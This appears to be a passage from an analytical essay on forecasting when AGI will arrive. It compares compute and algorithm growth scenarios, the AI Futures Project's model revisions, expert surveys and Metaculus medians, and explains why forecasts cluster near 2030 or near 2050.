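charlieoneill concedes that the pivots depend on one another, but a rule that counts answers ignores this. Revenue pays for chips, so disappointing revenue would also slow hardware. Chips run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower hardware growth would probably slow algorithms too. Better algorithms in turn make AI more useful to customers, who then pay more for it.

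Forecasters already allow for some of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on the chance that six years of AI progress will happen in two, sometime in the next few years. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) put it at 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

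A single observation can also affect a forecast in two ways. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* notes that a more useful AI speeds up AI research and is also a sign that later milestones are closer. Partly for this reason, its author, who had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, came to expect it to be faster.

The effect of such links is easiest to see with just two uncertain quantities. Suppose compute grows either 5x or 1.4x a year, algorithms improve either 3x or 1.6x, and each has even odds. With the reference calculation's gap of 4 orders of magnitude, the crossing takes this many years:

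| | Algorithms 3x | Algorithms 1.6x |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Compute 1.4x | 6.4 | 11.4 |

If the two are independent, each outcome has a 25% chance. If they always move together, the only possible waits are 3.4 and 11.4 years, each with a 50% chance. The chance of a wait longer than seven years then rises from 25% to 50%, and the average wait rises from 6.4 to 7.4 years, although the odds for each quantity taken alone haven't changed. A forecaster who treats linked quantities as independent will therefore be too confident in the middle dates.

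Regulation can narrow the forecast, because fast progress makes governments and companies more likely to slow development. If fast algorithms always led to a cap on compute and slow ones never did, the only remaining outcomes would be 6.4 years with fast algorithms and 4.4 years with slow ones. In practice, fast progress is much less certain to lead to restrictions, and the laws in force so far have hardly slowed anything. This link is therefore probably weaker than the ones that widen the forecast.

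The table also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of how fast compute grows. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, the worst case grows from 11.4 years to about 21.

### How much effective compute does AGI need?

Setting the growth rates to the ends of their plausible ranges shows how far they can move the date. At the fast end, compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve sixfold, and AI doubles the pace of that algorithmic progress. Effective compute then grows by 0.70 + 2 × 0.78, or about 2.26 orders of magnitude a year. At the slow end, compute grows 1.4-fold and algorithms improve 1.6-fold, so effective compute grows by only 0.35 orders of magnitude a year.

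| Gap in orders of magnitude | Fast growth | Recent trend | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 10 months | 2.9 years |
| 4 | 1.8 years | 3.4 years | 11.4 years |
| 8 | 3.5 years | 6.8 years | 23 years |

The slow case takes 6.4 times as long as the fast one. Increasing the gap from 1 to 8, the span of Davidson's plausible range, makes the time eight times as long. So the amount of additional effective compute AGI requires, which the post doesn't list, matters at least as much as everything the pivots imply about growth rates.

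Suppose AI passes the 20% mark, where the crossing starts, at the beginning of 2027. With a gap of 4, even the slow case ends in 2038, so pessimistic answers don't push AGI past 2040 unless algorithms also depend on compute. With a gap of 8, even the fast case ends in mid-2030, just after the range the post gives for optimistic answers. Changing the starting point would shift all these dates by the same amount.

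Much of the wait for AGI can also come before the crossing begins. In Davidson's 2023 forecast, the crossing took only about three of the 20 years until AGI, though this figure is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. Most of the wait was evidently the time needed to reach the 20% mark, which depends on the total effective compute AGI requires.

Some researchers would reject the idea of a fixed gap. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. If the first group is right, more compute won't close the gap until someone makes that breakthrough. The sample is small, but the doubt is common, and none of the five pivots covers it.

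### What moves the published models

Davidson's model gives some idea of how much feedback between the quantities affects a date. Letting AI speed up research and the economy in the model shortened the crossing from 12 years to five.

If every task in Epoch AI's GATE model needed ten times as much computing power, effective compute would have to grow another tenfold before the same share of work was automated. That would take ten months at the recent trend and almost three years at the slow rate above. The delay in GATE could be longer, because spending on chips comes out of economic output, whose growth would also be delayed.

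The AI Futures Project publishes what changed whenever it revises its forecast, so its model is the most informative of the three on this point. Its main milestone is the automated coder, which could replace the leading company's human programmers. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Two of the revised inputs can be compared in months.

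- Kokotajlo had assumed that the time horizon on METR's coding tasks doubled every 5.5 months, and shortened this to 4. Lifland chose 4.5. METR had released a new version of its test, and three new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) had kept up the faster trend.
- Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

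The 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours in April. If a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 12 doublings, and reaching one year takes a little over ten. With simple exponential growth, the faster doubling alone brings the milestone forward by 18 months, and lowering the requirement from three years to one alone brings it forward by about nine. The model's median moved less than the two changes together would imply, probably because doublings in the model already get shorter as the milestone approaches.

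The revision to the trend rests on METR's measurements, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the lower requirement to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". The requirement is this forecasting model's version of the gap, and it fell by a factor of three because of a judgement about one product. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked for a measure of how sensitive the dates were to such events.

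The coding-uplift method that the group added in August depends less on the threshold. Changing Kokotajlo's inputs (an uplift of 2x, a gain that doubles every five months and a threshold of 20x) one at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold is 32x | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |
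| Uplift in August was only 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Uplift in August was only 1.04x | Spring 2030 |

Raising the threshold by more than half delays the date by four months, while the uncertainty about present uplift can shift it by up to two years. The 1.04x and 1.2x figures come from a METR experiment that METR thinks understated the gain. The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, first at 1.25x and seven months later at 4x. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the staff overestimate their speed-up, but point out that a constant bias would not distort the growth rate much.

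The August medians were about half a year earlier than the April ones. The group had compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, AI Futures Project calculations put the automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo noted that 60% would mean early 2028. The forecasts changed again in November because of METR's report on Anthropic.

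The forecasters adjust their model's results. Lifland makes his date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He did the same in 2025, when the older model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030. He now thinks 2030 was closer. Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and reduced it to 60%.

These corrections hardly affect the early end of the forecasts but have a large effect on the late end. In the August forecasts, all three gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by a date in the first half of 2027, but their dates for a 90% chance were spread over four decades, with Halstead's (January 2050) in the middle. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, part of the reason for the late dates is that compute and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in later years,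 so if AI misses the milestone during the current boom, each further step will take longer.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Expert surveys give much later dates, but they also set harder conditions. In April and May 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. These dates are for when most panellists agree that AGI exists by the panel's strict standard for capability and cost.

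These dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. The panel's later tenth wave, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about the consequences of slow or rapid progress and doesn't update the AGI date.

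The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest round. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate almost everything in the dispute over the pivots.

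About 10% of the researchers invited to the newest round responded, and 1,580 gave usable answers. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. That could make the median too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

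Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two AGI questions, each settled by a list of tests. In July 2026, its forecasters predicted August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the harder "first general AI system".

| Forecast | When collected | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | November 2027 |
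| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | January 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2047 |
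| Experts on the panel | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

The dates in the two AI Impacts rows are 56 years apart, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A survey median of 2042 or 2050 is therefore compatible with quite a wide range of beliefs about AI.

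Some newer forecasts are earlier but harder to use. In the Cybernews survey, 22% of researchers said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years, but AGI in that survey meant only matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. In October, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody will be able to score this prediction because it has no definition. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

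In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations for the next year or two. It is a weaker reason to distrust their expectations for 2050, because somebody can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that the last tasks in most jobs will take decades to automate.

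### Why some medians are near 2030 and others near 2050

Definitions explain a large part of the difference. An AI coder that replaces a company's programmers can exist years before an affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job. The AI Futures dates are also based on the assumption that only technical feasibility limits the pace, while the panel's experts can allow for laws, wars and shortages. If AGI is taken to mean an economic transformation, the fourth pivot alone can account for the remaining decades.

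Sarma and colleagues still find a lot of disagreement when definitions and information are the same. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding in capability as the panel's definition. Two people could share such a definition, agree about nearly everything companies report today, and still forecast dates 15 years apart.

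Suppose both forecasters expect present trends to continue until the end of 2029, after which limits on chip factories hold compute growth to 1.5x a year. Both also expect AI to pass the 20% mark at the start of 2027. Their expected AGI dates then depend on the gap and on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

| Gap in orders of magnitude | Algorithms keep improving 3x a year | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
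|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 6 | 2033 | 2038 |
| 8 | 2036 | 2045 |

If the gap is 4, the boom almost closes it before the slowdown starts, so the second pivot changes the date by only a year. If the gap is 8, more than half of it remains when the slowdown starts, and the same pivot changes the date by nine years. Forecasters with medians near 2030 mostly assume that AGI is close enough to reach during the boom. Those with medians in the 2040s must assume either a larger gap and algorithms that depend on hardware, or a 20% mark that is still years away. The revenue pivot matters mainly if disappointing sales end the boom early, and regulation matters only if it stops progress for years.

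The panel's other answers suggest that its experts expected a slowdown well before 2030. In April the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is one doubling about every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2024. But the median expert expected eight hours only in 2030, so the next 1.2 doublings would take three to four years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. (The medians for different questions come from different people, so they needn't fit together perfectly.)

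METR's 8 May reading of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the newest models would mean they have already passed that point, although Naam's data from real tasks at OpenAI and Google are much less impressive. If METR confirms eight hours by the middle of 2027, experts who still expect AGI around 2050 will need a reason other than slow progress on software tasks, such as the difficulty of getting from well-specified programming to the rest of people's jobs.
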